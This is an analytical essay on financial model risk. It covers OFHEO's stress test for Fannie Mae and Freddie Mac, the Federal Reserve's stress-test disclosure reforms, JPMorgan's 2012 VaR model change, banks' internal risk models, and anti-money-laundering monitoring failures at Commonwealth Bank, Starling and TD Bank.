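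OFHEO had deliberately left out future loans. Including them would have meant guessing how many loans the companies would add and how risky those loans would be. In 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised against including them because the assumptions would be "inherently speculative". The advice was reasonable, but without future loans the test measured only whether the companies could survive if they took on no new business, and people read a pass as a sign of the companies' future health.

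### Whether OFHEO could have changed the model

The law, rather than automation bias, may explain why the coefficients stayed the same for seven years. Congress required OFHEO to put the stress test through public notice and comment, publish it, and specify it in enough detail for anyone with the data to apply it. Mark Kinsey, then OFHEO's acting director, told a House subcommittee in 1999 that the model "can't be a black box". OFHEO therefore wrote every equation and coefficient into the regulation, and any material change required another round of rulemaking.

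OFHEO was also politically weak. It depended on Congress for its budget every year, could not put a failed company into receivership and could not sue on its own behalf. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and their employees gave another $16.5 million to political campaigns. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in OFHEO's initial budget authorisation for 2005 would have withheld money until its director, Armando Falcon, was replaced.

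These obstacles did not legally prohibit OFHEO from re-estimating the coefficients. Congress had fixed the interest-rate shocks and the definition of the benchmark loss, but not the coefficients. OFHEO could also amend the rule, as it did with technical amendments in December 2006. The disclosure requirements applied to the official test, so OFHEO could have run a re-estimated model alongside it for its own information.

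OFHEO also had some discretion over capital. After the accounting failures, it required both companies to hold 30% more than the minimum requirement. It cut that surcharge to 20% after the fourth quarter of 2007, the quarter in which a re-estimated model would have shown losses above the minimum. A second model might at least have given officials a reason to keep the surcharge at 30%.

It is harder to establish what OFHEO's staff thought of the model. An earlier draft, *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), called the episode a cautionary tale about over-reliance on stress testing, but also said it was unclear exactly why the model had not been updated. There is better evidence of misplaced trust among outsiders, such as the economists who put the risk of insolvency at effectively zero. Law and politics explain OFHEO's outdated coefficients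 at least as well as excessive trust in the model does.

Publication may also have done harm by showing the companies which risks the model missed. The 2013 draft states that they were able to take on such risks, for example by buying loans to borrowers with weak credit histories. The 2015 version is more guarded, and its data support the claim only modestly. Among newly made loans, the credit score at the tenth percentile fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007, and loans grew only slightly relative to home values between 2006 and 2007. The companies also had little to gain from gaming the stress test, because the capital it required was already below their minimum capital requirement.

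### The Federal Reserve opens its models

The Federal Reserve has now adopted a similar disclosure policy for the largest American banks. Its first stress test, in 2009, covered 19 institutions, ten of which had to raise a total of $75 billion. Since 2020 the annual test has helped set each large bank's stress capital buffer, an amount of capital above the regulatory minimum. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, and cannot be less than 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. If a bank's ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the test, and its planned dividends are worth 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%.

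The Fed runs its own models on data from the banks, so it relies less on the banks' own models than JPMorgan's supervisors did in 2012. It used to publish the models' general structure and main variables but withheld much of the detail. In December 2024 bank trade associations sued, arguing that this violated the federal law on how agencies make rules. The Fed announced the same month that it would seek public comment on the models.

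*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a staff memo, set out the plan the Board proposed that October. The Fed would publish the equations, variables and coefficients of every model each year, along with the reasoning behind them. It would also invite comment on each year's scenarios, and on any material change to a model before the change takes effect. A change would count as material if it could move any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points, or the average bank's by 0.1.

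The Board adopted the plan by six votes to one on 30 September 2026, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). The final rules largely resemble the proposals, as the Brazilian news report *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* (TNOnline) explains. They also finalize the models for the 2027 test. From 2028, the Fed will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes together to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing total requirements.

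Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, argued for disclosure in a Federal Reserve press release (2025), saying that firms should be subject to clear rules and that nobody should set capital requirements out of public view. A bank that does not know how the Fed estimates its losses can hardly challenge a mistake. Aiken and colleagues added that comments from academics, analysts and banks should improve the models, and that with disclosure banks could plan their capital better and investors could judge banks' risks more accurately. In Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, the trade groups that sued said that flaws in the secret models had made requirements needlessly volatile and credit more expensive.

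OFHEO's history only partly supports the argument about outside scrutiny. Frame and colleagues could diagnose its model so precisely only because OFHEO had published everything. But the details had been public since 2001, and OFHEO still did not correct the model before 2008. The companies were not releasing data on individual loans at the time, so it was harder for outsiders to test the coefficients. Outside experts need data as well as equations, and they need a reason to spend months studying someone else's model.

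The main opponent has been Michael Barr, a Fed governor who became vice chair for supervision in 2022 and cast the only vote against the final rules. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, a speech given before the proposals came out, Barr (2025) cited OFHEO's test as a precedent for models that "ossify" when every change needs public comment. Barr also expected comments to push requirements only downward, because banks will object to assumptions that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that understate their risks.

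Barr gave an example of gaming from the Fed's own tests. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term hedges that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The hedges were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the hedges would have become too expensive to renew. The banks needed only a good guess at the scenario to do this. With the Fed's full equations, a bank could also look for assets whose risks the models underestimate.

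If many banks bought the same assets, they could suffer losses together. Barr (2025) warned of such a "model monoculture" in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, his dissent from the October proposals. In a monoculture, banks run their business to suit the Fed's models and neglect their own. Aiken and colleagues conceded that disclosure could contribute to such a monoculture and delay model changes while risks built up. Barr also objected that the Fed cannot take the details back once it has published them.

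The two sides also disagree about the effect on capital. Barr calculated that new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Fed expected changes to its model of bank revenue to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would use banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, giving them a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

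### How far the comparison holds

The danger of gaming looks greater for the Fed's test than it was for OFHEO's. A lower result on OFHEO's test would not have reduced the capital Fannie Mae had to hold, because the minimum requirement was already higher. But when a bank's stress capital buffer is above the 2.5% floor, every reduction in projected losses lowers the buffer.

The danger of stale coefficients looks smaller. The proposal defined a model change as a new model or "a conceptual change to an existing model", so the Fed could apparently re-estimate an existing model on new data, which OFHEO never did, without waiting for public comment. Adding a variable such as county unemployment would probably count as a conceptual change, and would require comment if it changed capital ratios enough. The Fed also has far more political independence than OFHEO had, and its scenarios are harsher.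 The 2026 test assumed that house prices would fall by about 30% and unemployment would peak at 10% (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The new process has already caused one delay. In February 2026 the Board voted to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could calculate them with models that reflected public comments. Bowman said that waiting would let the Fed correct any deficiencies in the models first. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, arguing that the Fed was freezing requirements at outdated levels and that the tests were already stagnating. A one-year pause during a change of system is weak evidence of lasting rigidity. Stronger evidence will be how long the Fed takes to make its first large model change that banks oppose.

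Averaging will also slow the response to new risks. If a bank's projected fall in capital grows from three percentage points to five, its buffer will rise by only one point in the first year. That would have weakened a late warning like the one from OFHEO's test. But Frame and colleagues worried that a sudden jump in required capital could itself do damage in a falling market, and averaging gives banks more time to adjust.

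Barr's alternative was to stop using the stress test to set the buffer. Fixed rules would set buffers at a level that kept total capital about the same, and the Fed could change its models and scenarios freely because they would no longer determine a legal requirement. Buffers would reflect each bank's risks less closely, though Barr would let the Board impose individual requirements in exceptional cases. A bad test result would no longer raise a bank's buffer automatically, so supervisors would have to decide to act on it. The Fed may be strong enough to do that over a large bank's objections, but OFHEO probably was not.

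## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and supervisors' trust in banks' own models

OFHEO and the Federal Reserve ran their own models. Bank supervisors also rely on models that the banks build and run, even though the banks benefit when those models show low risk.

### Why banks may use their own models

The first Basel agreement, in 1988, required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of almost any loan to a company. A €100 million loan required €8 million of capital whether the borrower was a solid manufacturer or a firm close to bankruptcy. Riskier borrowers pay more interest, so the rule rewarded banks for replacing safe loans with risky ones. Banks also had data on their borrowers that no supervisor had. The Basel Committee therefore let banks use their own risk estimates to calculate the capital they needed, for trading risk in 1996 and for loans in its 2004 agreement, Basel II.

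Under the advanced version of the Basel II approach, a bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year, how much the borrower will owe at default and what share of that amount the bank would lose. A formula turns these estimates into a capital requirement meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. The table applies the formula to €100 million of company loans that run for two and a half years, on which the bank would lose 45% of the amount owed after a default.

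| Estimated yearly probability of default | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6 million |
| 1% | €7.4 million |
| 2% | €9.2 million |

A bank that reports 0.5% when the truth is 1% saves about a quarter of the capital it should hold.

To get the supervisor's approval, banks must have at least five years of default data, and people independent of the lending staff must validate the model. Banks must also use the same ratings in their own lending decisions, on the theory that a bank is less likely to distort numbers it relies on itself. Supervisors read the documentation, question the modellers and test samples, and can refuse approval or demand extra capital.

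Models that supervisors have approved can still be flawed. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank re-examined already approved models at 65 large banks. It made more than 5,000 findings, and the corrections raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements are based, by about €275 billion. Supervisors can evidently find many problems when they look closely, but this review took five years and about 200 on-site investigations.

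### Value at risk

The standard measure of trading risk was value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days. If a trading desk lost more than $10 million on exactly five of the past 100 days, its one-day VaR at 95% confidence is about $10 million. The figure would be the same whether the desk lost $11 million or $500 million on each of those five days.

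If daily results follow a bell curve, 95% VaR is about 1.645 times their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. A desk with a standard deviation of $60 million has a VaR of about $99 million. If a mistake halves the measured standard deviation, VaR falls to about $49 million even though the desk's positions haven't changed.

### The model change of January 2012

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested deposits the bank had not lent out, about $350 billion at the end of 2011. A team in London also traded credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One of its traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the "London Whale" because his bets were big enough to move the market.

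Most of what outsiders know about the case comes from two investigations. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the American securities regulator, announced the bank's own task force report in January 2013 and conceded that regulators might take a different view of the facts. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, thought the task force had gone easy on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, because its view of his role matched his own. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a harsher account that March.

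In late 2011 senior managers told the CIO to reduce the capital its positions required. Selling would have meant taking losses, so the traders mostly added offsetting positions. According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012, measured by the net amount of debt its contracts covered.

The growth soon pushed the CIO over its VaR limit of $95 million, and in mid-January the whole bank exceeded its own limit of $125 million. Managers temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. According to JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), a set of interim slides, they did so because they expected a new CIO model to produce a lower VaR. The bank approved the model at the end of January and applied it from 27 January. The CIO's VaR for that day was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new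 one. The lower figure ended the breach, and the traders kept buying.

The model's developer had never built a VaR model. The bank's model reviewers knew that staff ran the calculation on spreadsheets, a process the task force report describes as "error prone". They approved it anyway, and the bank never automated it. The CIO's new chief risk officer was still learning the job, and some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders.

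One formula in the spreadsheet divided each change in a market rate by the sum of the old and new rates, when the developer had meant to divide by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, while dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) notes that the task force blamed part of the loss on the error. But the task force could not say how much the error had lowered VaR or when it had entered the spreadsheet. The bank had expected the new method to produce a much lower VaR, so the whole drop cannot simply be attributed to the error.

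The bank also gave investors the lower number, reporting in April an average VaR of $67 million for the CIO in the first quarter. On 10 May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. It also announced losses of $2 billion, which grew to at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year. JPMorgan's finance chief later told the securities regulator that the bank had not needed to disclose the change of model before May because it had reversed the change by then, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, a campaign group's repost of a news report. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) reports that by April 2013 the bank was on at least its fourth VaR model for the portfolio in 15 months.

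### Whether the model caused the loss

Days after the announcement, *JP Morgan's 'London whale' losses spark VAR debate* described experts who disagreed about whether VaR had contributed to the losses. Under the old model, the CIO would have stayed over its limit from January. The new model meant that nobody senior had to order the traders to cut their positions or keep raising the limit in writing.

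The bank had other warnings, though. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April 2012. By mid-April the portfolio exceeded the limit on its sensitivity to small moves in credit prices by more than 1,000%. Managers responded to several breaches by questioning the measure that had been breached.

In February, another of the bank's models estimated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, very close to the eventual loss. A senior CIO risk manager called such numbers "garbage". The estimate was for an extreme year, so its closeness to the actual loss was partly luck, but it was a reason to re-examine the portfolio.

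The CIO's staff accepted the model that let them keep trading and rejected the one that would have stopped them, so they did not trust models blindly. This resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in their experiments, except that the motive was a strong financial interest rather than prejudice. Teaching staff only to be sceptical of models might have given them more reasons to dismiss the $6.3 billion estimate.

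### What the supervisor knew

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises JPMorgan's main banking subsidiary and had dozens of examiners at the bank. According to the Senate subcommittee, the OCC received notices in January that the bank had exceeded its VaR limit and that a new model would soon cut the CIO's VaR substantially. The examiners did not ask how the portfolio's measured risk could fall by half without any sales.

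Supervisors also had worse information than the bank. In late January, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that it planned to shrink the portfolio, but then tripled it. The bank left CIO data out of some of its regular reports, and the OCC was slow to notice. Press stories about the London Whale in April led examiners to ask questions, but the bank described the trades as a hedge against a crisis, and for a time the OCC treated the matter as closed. In January 2013, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued consent orders requiring the bank to fix its controls.

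JPMorgan used this VaR figure for internal limits and its quarterly reports. Banks calculated VaR for capital requirements to a stricter standard, 99% confidence over ten days. The OCC's failure was therefore mainly that it accepted the bank's explanation of its own risk reports, rather than that it approved a bad capital model. American guidance from April 2011 already told banks to have independent people challenge their models, and JPMorgan had a review group to do this. An examiner could have made real progress by requesting both models' results on the same portfolio for every day of the quarter.

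### German banks' loan models

JPMorgan's case involved one office and a spreadsheet mistake, so it could be an isolated one. Broader evidence comes from Germany, which introduced Basel II in 2007 and let banks choose between their own models and a traditional approach that did not use their own risk estimates. Banks that chose models moved their loans over in stages, so Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, could use the German central bank's records of individual loans to compare the two approaches during the same period.

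*The limits of model-based regulation* found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and did so more where they gained more from it. The 2016 version puts the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which is a large error for loans to ordinary companies, where a bank might predict a rate of 1% or 2%. The 2014 version found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates, although their risk weights (the share of each loan that counts towards capital requirements) were significantly lower.

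Bad luck could explain part of the gap. Banks built these models on data from calmer years, and a deep recession began soon after they introduced them. A default estimate is meant to be right on average over many years, so it should be too low in a recession. But *Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, a related study of the German credit register, found no such error in banks' estimates for loans that remained under the traditional approach. Those estimates did not affect capital requirements, so the banks had no reason to understate them.

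Interest rates support the same conclusion. Banks charged more on the model-based loans, which suggests that loan officers knew these borrowers were riskier even though the regulatory model rated them as safer. If the banks had honestly mistaken the borrowers for safer ones, they would normally have charged them less. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone meant to deceive. A team that tries ten reasonable versions of a model and submits the one with the lowest capital requirement will produce the same pattern without lying, and a supervisor who sees only that version will have trouble objecting to it.

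Behn and colleagues also reported that large banks, which could afford to build models, gained most. Their capital requirements fell, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had kept the traditional approach.

### Different answers for the same portfolio

The Basel Committee tested models more directly by asking banks to assess the same hypothetical assets. In its January 2013 study of trading risk, the strictest bank's models required more than twice as much capital as the most lenient bank's for the same diversified portfolio.

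The Committee's July 2013 study of loans drew on data from more than 100 large banks. It attributed up to three-quarters of the differences in their average risk weights to differences in the assets they held, and the rest to the banks' and supervisors' own practices. In one part of the study, 32 banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers. Their estimates implied that, in the extreme cases, two banks with the same assets and capital could report capital ratios of 8% and 12% against a benchmark of 10%. Most of the 32 banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark.

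These studies cannot show which banks were right, and some variety is healthy because it guards against the monoculture that Barr warned of. The loan study also found that banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on the absolute level of risk, which determines the capital requirement.

That pattern supports part of the case for internal models. Ranking borrowers takes detailed knowledge that banks have and that a table of fixed weights can't reflect. Defenders also argue that the prospect of lower capital requirements persuaded banks to collect better data and hire better risk managers. Both points are reasonable, but a supervisor can accept them without accepting the bank's estimate of the level of risk.

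### Rules that limit reliance on models

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with what happened. At 99% confidence, a bank's losses should exceed its daily VaR on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. Under the 1996 rules, if losses exceeded VaR on ten or more days, the multiplier used to calculate required capital from VaR rose from three to four. If a bank's model reported half the true VaR and its results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed the reported figure on about 31 days, so a supervisor would notice well before the year ended.

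However, back-testing is reliable only if the reported results are accurate. JPMorgan's London traders had begun to value their positions at favorable prices to hide losses, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter income by $660 million before tax. A test against the traders' valuations would have missed some of the days with large losses.

It also works poorly for loans. Suppose a bank predicts that five of its 1,000 loans, or 0.5%, will default in a year. If that rate is right, ten or more will default in only about 3% of years. If the true rate is 1%, a supervisor who waits for ten defaults before objecting will catch the error in only about 54% of years. Defaults also tend to come together in recessions, which makes it even harder to tell whether the model is wrong or the bank was unlucky.

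The Basel Committee therefore added limits that apply even if nobody can prove a model wrong. The leverage ratio requires Tier 1 capital, mostly shareholders' money, of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, regardless of risk. Under the output floor, which the Committee agreed in December 2017, a bank's use of models cannot reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the Committee's standard weights would give.

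A hypothetical bank has €150 billion of exposures. Its risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standard weights and €60 billion under its own models, and its minimum Tier 1 capital is 6% of risk-weighted assets.

| Rule | Tier 1 capital required |
|---|---|
| The bank's models alone | €3.6 billion |
| Models with the output floor | €4.35 billion |
| Leverage ratio | €4.5 billion |

A bank whose leverage ratio demands more capital than its models do gains nothing by making those models more optimistic. But it has a reason to take more risk, because it can swap safe assets for riskier ones without needing more capital until the risk-based requirement reaches the leverage requirement. This was the original complaint against the 1988 rules. The output floor reduces the problem because the standard weights still vary somewhat with risk. But the floor applies to the bank's total, so a bank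 whose models give 85% of the standard figure can lower its risk estimates a good deal before the floor stops it.

A crude capital rule protects a bank from errors in its models only if the requirement is high enough, and Congress set the minimum for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac too low.

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a Cato Institute summary of their research, Behn and colleagues argue that simpler, more transparent rules would work better than adding complexity to a model-based system. The output floor doesn't quite meet that aim, because a bank that uses models now has to run two full calculations.

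### American and European rules

The United States already limits internal models more tightly than Basel does. Under a 2010 law, the largest banks must meet the higher of two capital requirements, one calculated with their own models and the other with standard American risk weights. In July 2023 federal bank regulators proposed to abolish internal models for credit risk but keep them for some trading risk. Banks opposed the package, mainly because it would have raised their capital requirements, and the regulators published new capital proposals in March 2026. Unless Congress changes the 2010 law, no new rule can let a bank's models take its requirement below the generally applicable standard.

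The European Union still lets banks use internal models and is phasing in the floor, which started at 50% in January 2025, rose to 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. Concessions for some mortgages and for companies without a credit rating last until the end of 2032. The European Commission has twice postponed the new rules for trading risk, the second time to January 2027, because it did not want European banks to face them before their American competitors. Those rules replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, so a desk that loses $500 million on its five bad days will no longer get the same risk figure as one that loses $11 million.

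## Money-laundering controls that nobody checked

A bank eventually loses money if its capital model is bad, but it usually loses nothing when its software misses a money launderer, and it may never find out. The software can therefore fail for years while managers and supervisors assume that it works. This happened at Commonwealth Bank of Australia and at Starling, a British app-based bank. Managers at TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian banking group, knew about large gaps in its controls and left them open, largely to save money.

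### How a payment becomes a report

Transaction monitoring works in steps that turn a stream of payments into a much smaller number of reports to the authorities. A failure at one step can go unnoticed because the later steps still process whatever reaches them as normal. The examples in the table come from official documents on the three banks: Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018), which includes facts that the bank agreed with its regulator; the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) on Starling; and the *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) on TD Bank from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the money-laundering rules. TD accepted the penalty but admitted only the facts in its guilty pleas to US Department of Justice charges (2024).

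| Step | What should happen | A silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Each payment reaches the monitoring software with the right labels | TD's data gave the United States as the destination of about 7% of outgoing international wires in June 2023 |
| Scenarios and thresholds | The software looks for set patterns, such as $10,000 arriving within five days | TD "paused" a scenario for large cash deposits by businesses in 2011 and left it off for at least a decade |
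| Alert | A match opens an alert for staff to examine | Starling's sanctions screening raised no alerts on individual customers for seven months |
| Human review | An analyst investigates, then closes the alert or passes it to a senior colleague | TD's investigators closed alerts on a group of precious-metals dealers if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels" |
| Report | The bank tells the authorities what it suspects | Commonwealth Bank's staff did not report suspicious activity if they had reported something similar on the same account in the past three months |

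American and Australian banks must report cash transactions of about $10,000 or more in local currency, whether or not they look suspicious. Software can file these reports without anyone reviewing them.

Sanctions screening compares customers and payments with an official list of people and organisations whose assets the government has frozen. A bank should screen customers before opening their accounts and again when the list changes. Names have variant spellings, so the software has to accept near matches. If the matching is too loose, staff get more alerts about innocent people than they can handle, and if it is too strict, a listed person can get through by dropping a middle name.

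### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank has a million customers, ten of whom are on the sanctions list, and its software flags all ten plus 1% of everyone else. Staff then receive about 10,000 alerts, of which ten are real, so an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right 99.9% of the time.

When Starling screened 3.5 million customers against the full sanctions list in February 2023, it got about 48,000 alerts. According to the FCA's notice, at least one listed person had opened an account during the four years the FCA examined. Starling also re-screened almost four million past payments and got an alert for one in five. Transaction monitoring produces a higher share of useful alerts. Commonwealth Bank's staff handled about 234,000 alerts in six years and filed more than 44,000 reports of suspicious activity. Roughly four out of five alerts therefore led to no report, although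 the proportion is uncertain because one report can cover several alerts.

The experiments on reviewers suggest that rare errors are hard to catch. People also learn to take shortcuts after a long run of false alerts. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted by American Banker, warns that experts can accept an output because it fits a familiar pattern, before they have analysed it. TD's investigators seem to have made this mistake with the precious-metals dealers. A metals dealer paying a jeweller looks normal, so they closed the alerts despite the huge amounts of cash going into the accounts.

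Managers can count false alerts and know what each one costs in salaries, but they can't count the launderers the software missed, so they tend to adjust the software to produce fewer false alerts. TD's early tests of its scenarios concentrated on reducing false alerts. After a 2018 audit found that the scenarios did not cover every country the bank considered high-risk, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false alerts, and staff could remove countries from the list but not add any.

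Reducing false alerts is a reasonable aim, since it gives analysts more time for the real ones. But unless a bank also samples the payments that raised no alert, it can't tell whether the system has become more precise or is just missing more suspicious payments.

### Commonwealth Bank's missing code

In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them to an account immediately. Software searched the machines' records for two transaction codes and reported each cash deposit of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency and anti-money-laundering regulator. This process worked when the bank tested it at launch.

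That November the bank introduced a third code, 5000, to remove an error message that customers saw in online banking, but nobody added it to the reporting software. Over almost three years the bank failed to report 53,506 large deposits on time, worth A$624.7 million. They made up about 95% of the large cash deposits at the machines, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited* (2018), the judgment that set the penalty. About A$17.5 million of the money had links to police investigations of laundering syndicates.

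AUSTRAC found the fault by comparing two kinds of report. On 7 August 2015 the bank reported suspicious activity that included two large cash deposits. Four days later AUSTRAC asked why it could not find the large-cash reports required for both deposits. The bank traced the problem to the missing code and filed all the overdue reports by 24 September.

Counting the bank's reports would not have revealed the fault, because the missing ones made up only 2.3% of the large-cash reports the bank owed. The number of reports did not drop suddenly either, because the bank had only 58 machines when the fault began. AUSTRAC might have found the fault up to 17 months earlier with the comparison that worked in 2015, because the bank had been reporting suspected laundering through the machines since March 2014. That depends on how many of those reports mentioned deposits of A$10,000 or more, and launderers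 often keep their deposits below that amount.

AUSTRAC had much less chance of noticing a second fault, because a monitoring alert that is never generated leaves no trace outside the bank. In October 2012 Commonwealth Bank merged data from two systems and left blank the field that marked 778,370 accounts as personal or commercial. Some monitoring rules depended on this field, so they did not work properly on those accounts. The bank discovered the error itself in June 2014 and corrected the code that September, but took until October 2015 to restore monitoring on every account.

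The clearest sign of over-reliance came after the bank had fixed both faults. In July 2016 it assessed the laundering risk of the deposit machines and rated the underlying risk as high but the remaining risk as low, because its transaction monitoring covered the machines. The bank cited its reports of suspicious deposits as evidence that the monitoring worked. Those reports showed that the system caught some launderers, but not how many it missed. By then the bank had also known for about a year that criminal syndicates were laundering millions of dollars through the machines. It did not begin to limit daily deposits until November 2017, three months after AUSTRAC sued.

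The court imposed an A$700 million penalty in June 2018 for these and other breaches, and found that none was deliberate. Bright Law's *AUSTRAC settles CBA AML/CTF civil penalty action* repeats a press report that A$125 million of this was for the late reports and A$100 million for the poorly monitored accounts.

### Starling's short list

From 20 July 2017, a wrong setting made Starling's software check individual customers against only those people on the British sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residency, 39 of the 3,088 on the list. Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, according to the FCA, and kept no record of testing the screening in that time.

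Starling's compliance and risk staff found the fault on 30 January 2023, when they reviewed the whole screening process. The software had raised no alerts about individual customers since 1 July 2022. Nobody had noticed because managers received no figures on alerts. Once Starling had corrected the setting, the software produced about one alert for every 73 customers, so a monthly count would have made it obvious that zero was wrong. Staff could also have exposed the fault with a simpler test, by entering any of the other 3,049 names on the list.

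The FCA had noticed the narrow screening almost two years earlier. In March 2021 it wrote to Starling that the bank, contrary to its own policy, was screening customers only against listed people known to live in the UK or have links to it. The FCA asked Starling to bring its policy into line with its practice and to consider screening more widely. It seems to have treated the narrow screening as a questionable choice, since Starling had accepted the risk of opening an account for a listed person whose move to Britain the authorities had missed. The FCA's notice does not explain why the cause, a wrong setting, was found only in 2023. Perhaps the people who answered the FCA's questions in 2021 had thought the setting was deliberate.

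The FCA could therefore have found this fault without better data. It had the crucial fact and could have asked Starling to show that the system recognised a few names from the list.

The £28.96 million fine was for more than the screening. In September 2021 Starling had agreed to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers, but it then opened 54,359 such accounts. Nobody had told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems that the restriction existed.

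### What TD Bank left out

TD Bank's software did not examine 92% of the bank's transactions between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, according to the US Department of Justice. Those transactions were worth about $18.3 trillion. They made up 74% of the total by value, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*, and many were lower-risk. TD left out nearly all domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network used to pay American wages and bills, as well as most cheques and payments through apps such as Venmo.

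TD did monitor some payments, but with scenarios that could hardly ever flag them. Zelle, a payment service that TD launched for personal customers in 2017, limited transfers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. TD added Zelle to a scenario designed for wire transfers, which raised an alert when an account received at least $10,000 within five business days. A single sender could trigger it only by using the full 30-day allowance in those five days. TD expected fewer than ten alerts a month from scenarios like this, yet it repeatedly cited them to at least one regulator as evidence that it monitored Zelle, without mentioning the thresholds.

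The gaps helped criminals. Between January 2018 and February 2021, the money launderer Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through TD. The Department of Justice calculated that the cash-deposit scenario TD had switched off would have raised 271 alerts on business accounts his network controlled, and another 161 on an account where a second network deposited more than $122 million in cash.

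TD's branch staff noticed suspicious activity that the software missed. When Sze's network bought more than $1 million of bank cheques with cash in one day, an employee asked how that was not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Branches also sent warnings to the investigators, who were short of staff and told some branches to stop sending warnings about customers already under review. Several employees took this to mean that the bank was comfortable with the activity.

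In 2020 an executive regularly received reports that singled out the network's purchases as extreme. She did not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were also receiving them, but she was the only one.

People within TD knew that the bank was not monitoring domestic ACH payments. Staff proposed a monitoring scenario for them in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal review in 2017 recorded that nobody was monitoring these payments. Later reviews wrongly stated that the system covered ACH, because it did check the small share of ACH payments that were international and nobody tested whether it checked the rest. In 2023 TD compared the old software with its planned replacement and rediscovered the gap. Between August 2023 and February 2024, executives saw at least four presentations on the difference between the two systems. One showed that the new system would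 cover an extra $220 billion of transactions a month. TD began to reduce the risk only after one of its regulators learned of the gaps.

FinCEN could not have spotted the missing reports by counting, because it receives a bank's reports but not the payments behind them. It might have noticed that TD's reports contained few ACH payments compared with those of similar banks. The OCC, which supervised both TD and JPMorgan, was better placed because its examiners could have asked for records and compared the total value of TD's payments with the total that went through the monitoring software. According to Courthouse News, federal regulators had raised concerns about TD's monitoring over the previous decade. However, they had apparently not established how much it left out.

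TD's penalties totaled about $3.09 billion in October 2024, including most of the $1.3 billion that FinCEN assessed. Financial Services Perspectives (2024) describes TD as the first bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering.

### Misplaced trust or deliberate saving

A bank's response when it learns of a fault is a fair guide to whether it trusted its software too much or was trying to save money. Commonwealth Bank fixed its large-cash reporting within about three weeks of AUSTRAC's question. Starling corrected its setting in 11 days. TD's executives had months of evidence that their software skipped most payments, and did nothing until a regulator found out.

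There is also direct evidence that TD chose to save money. Its managers worked under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant that departments' budgets should not grow even though revenue did. Two senior managers listed keeping to it as an achievement in their self-assessments. TD spent less on its American money-laundering controls in 2021 than in 2018, while its American profits rose by about 26%. In late 2021 managers described new scenarios as "regrettable spend" unless they were absolutely necessary. TD later estimated that it would need almost three times as many staff to handle the alerts from proper monitoring, which gives some idea of how much it had been saving.

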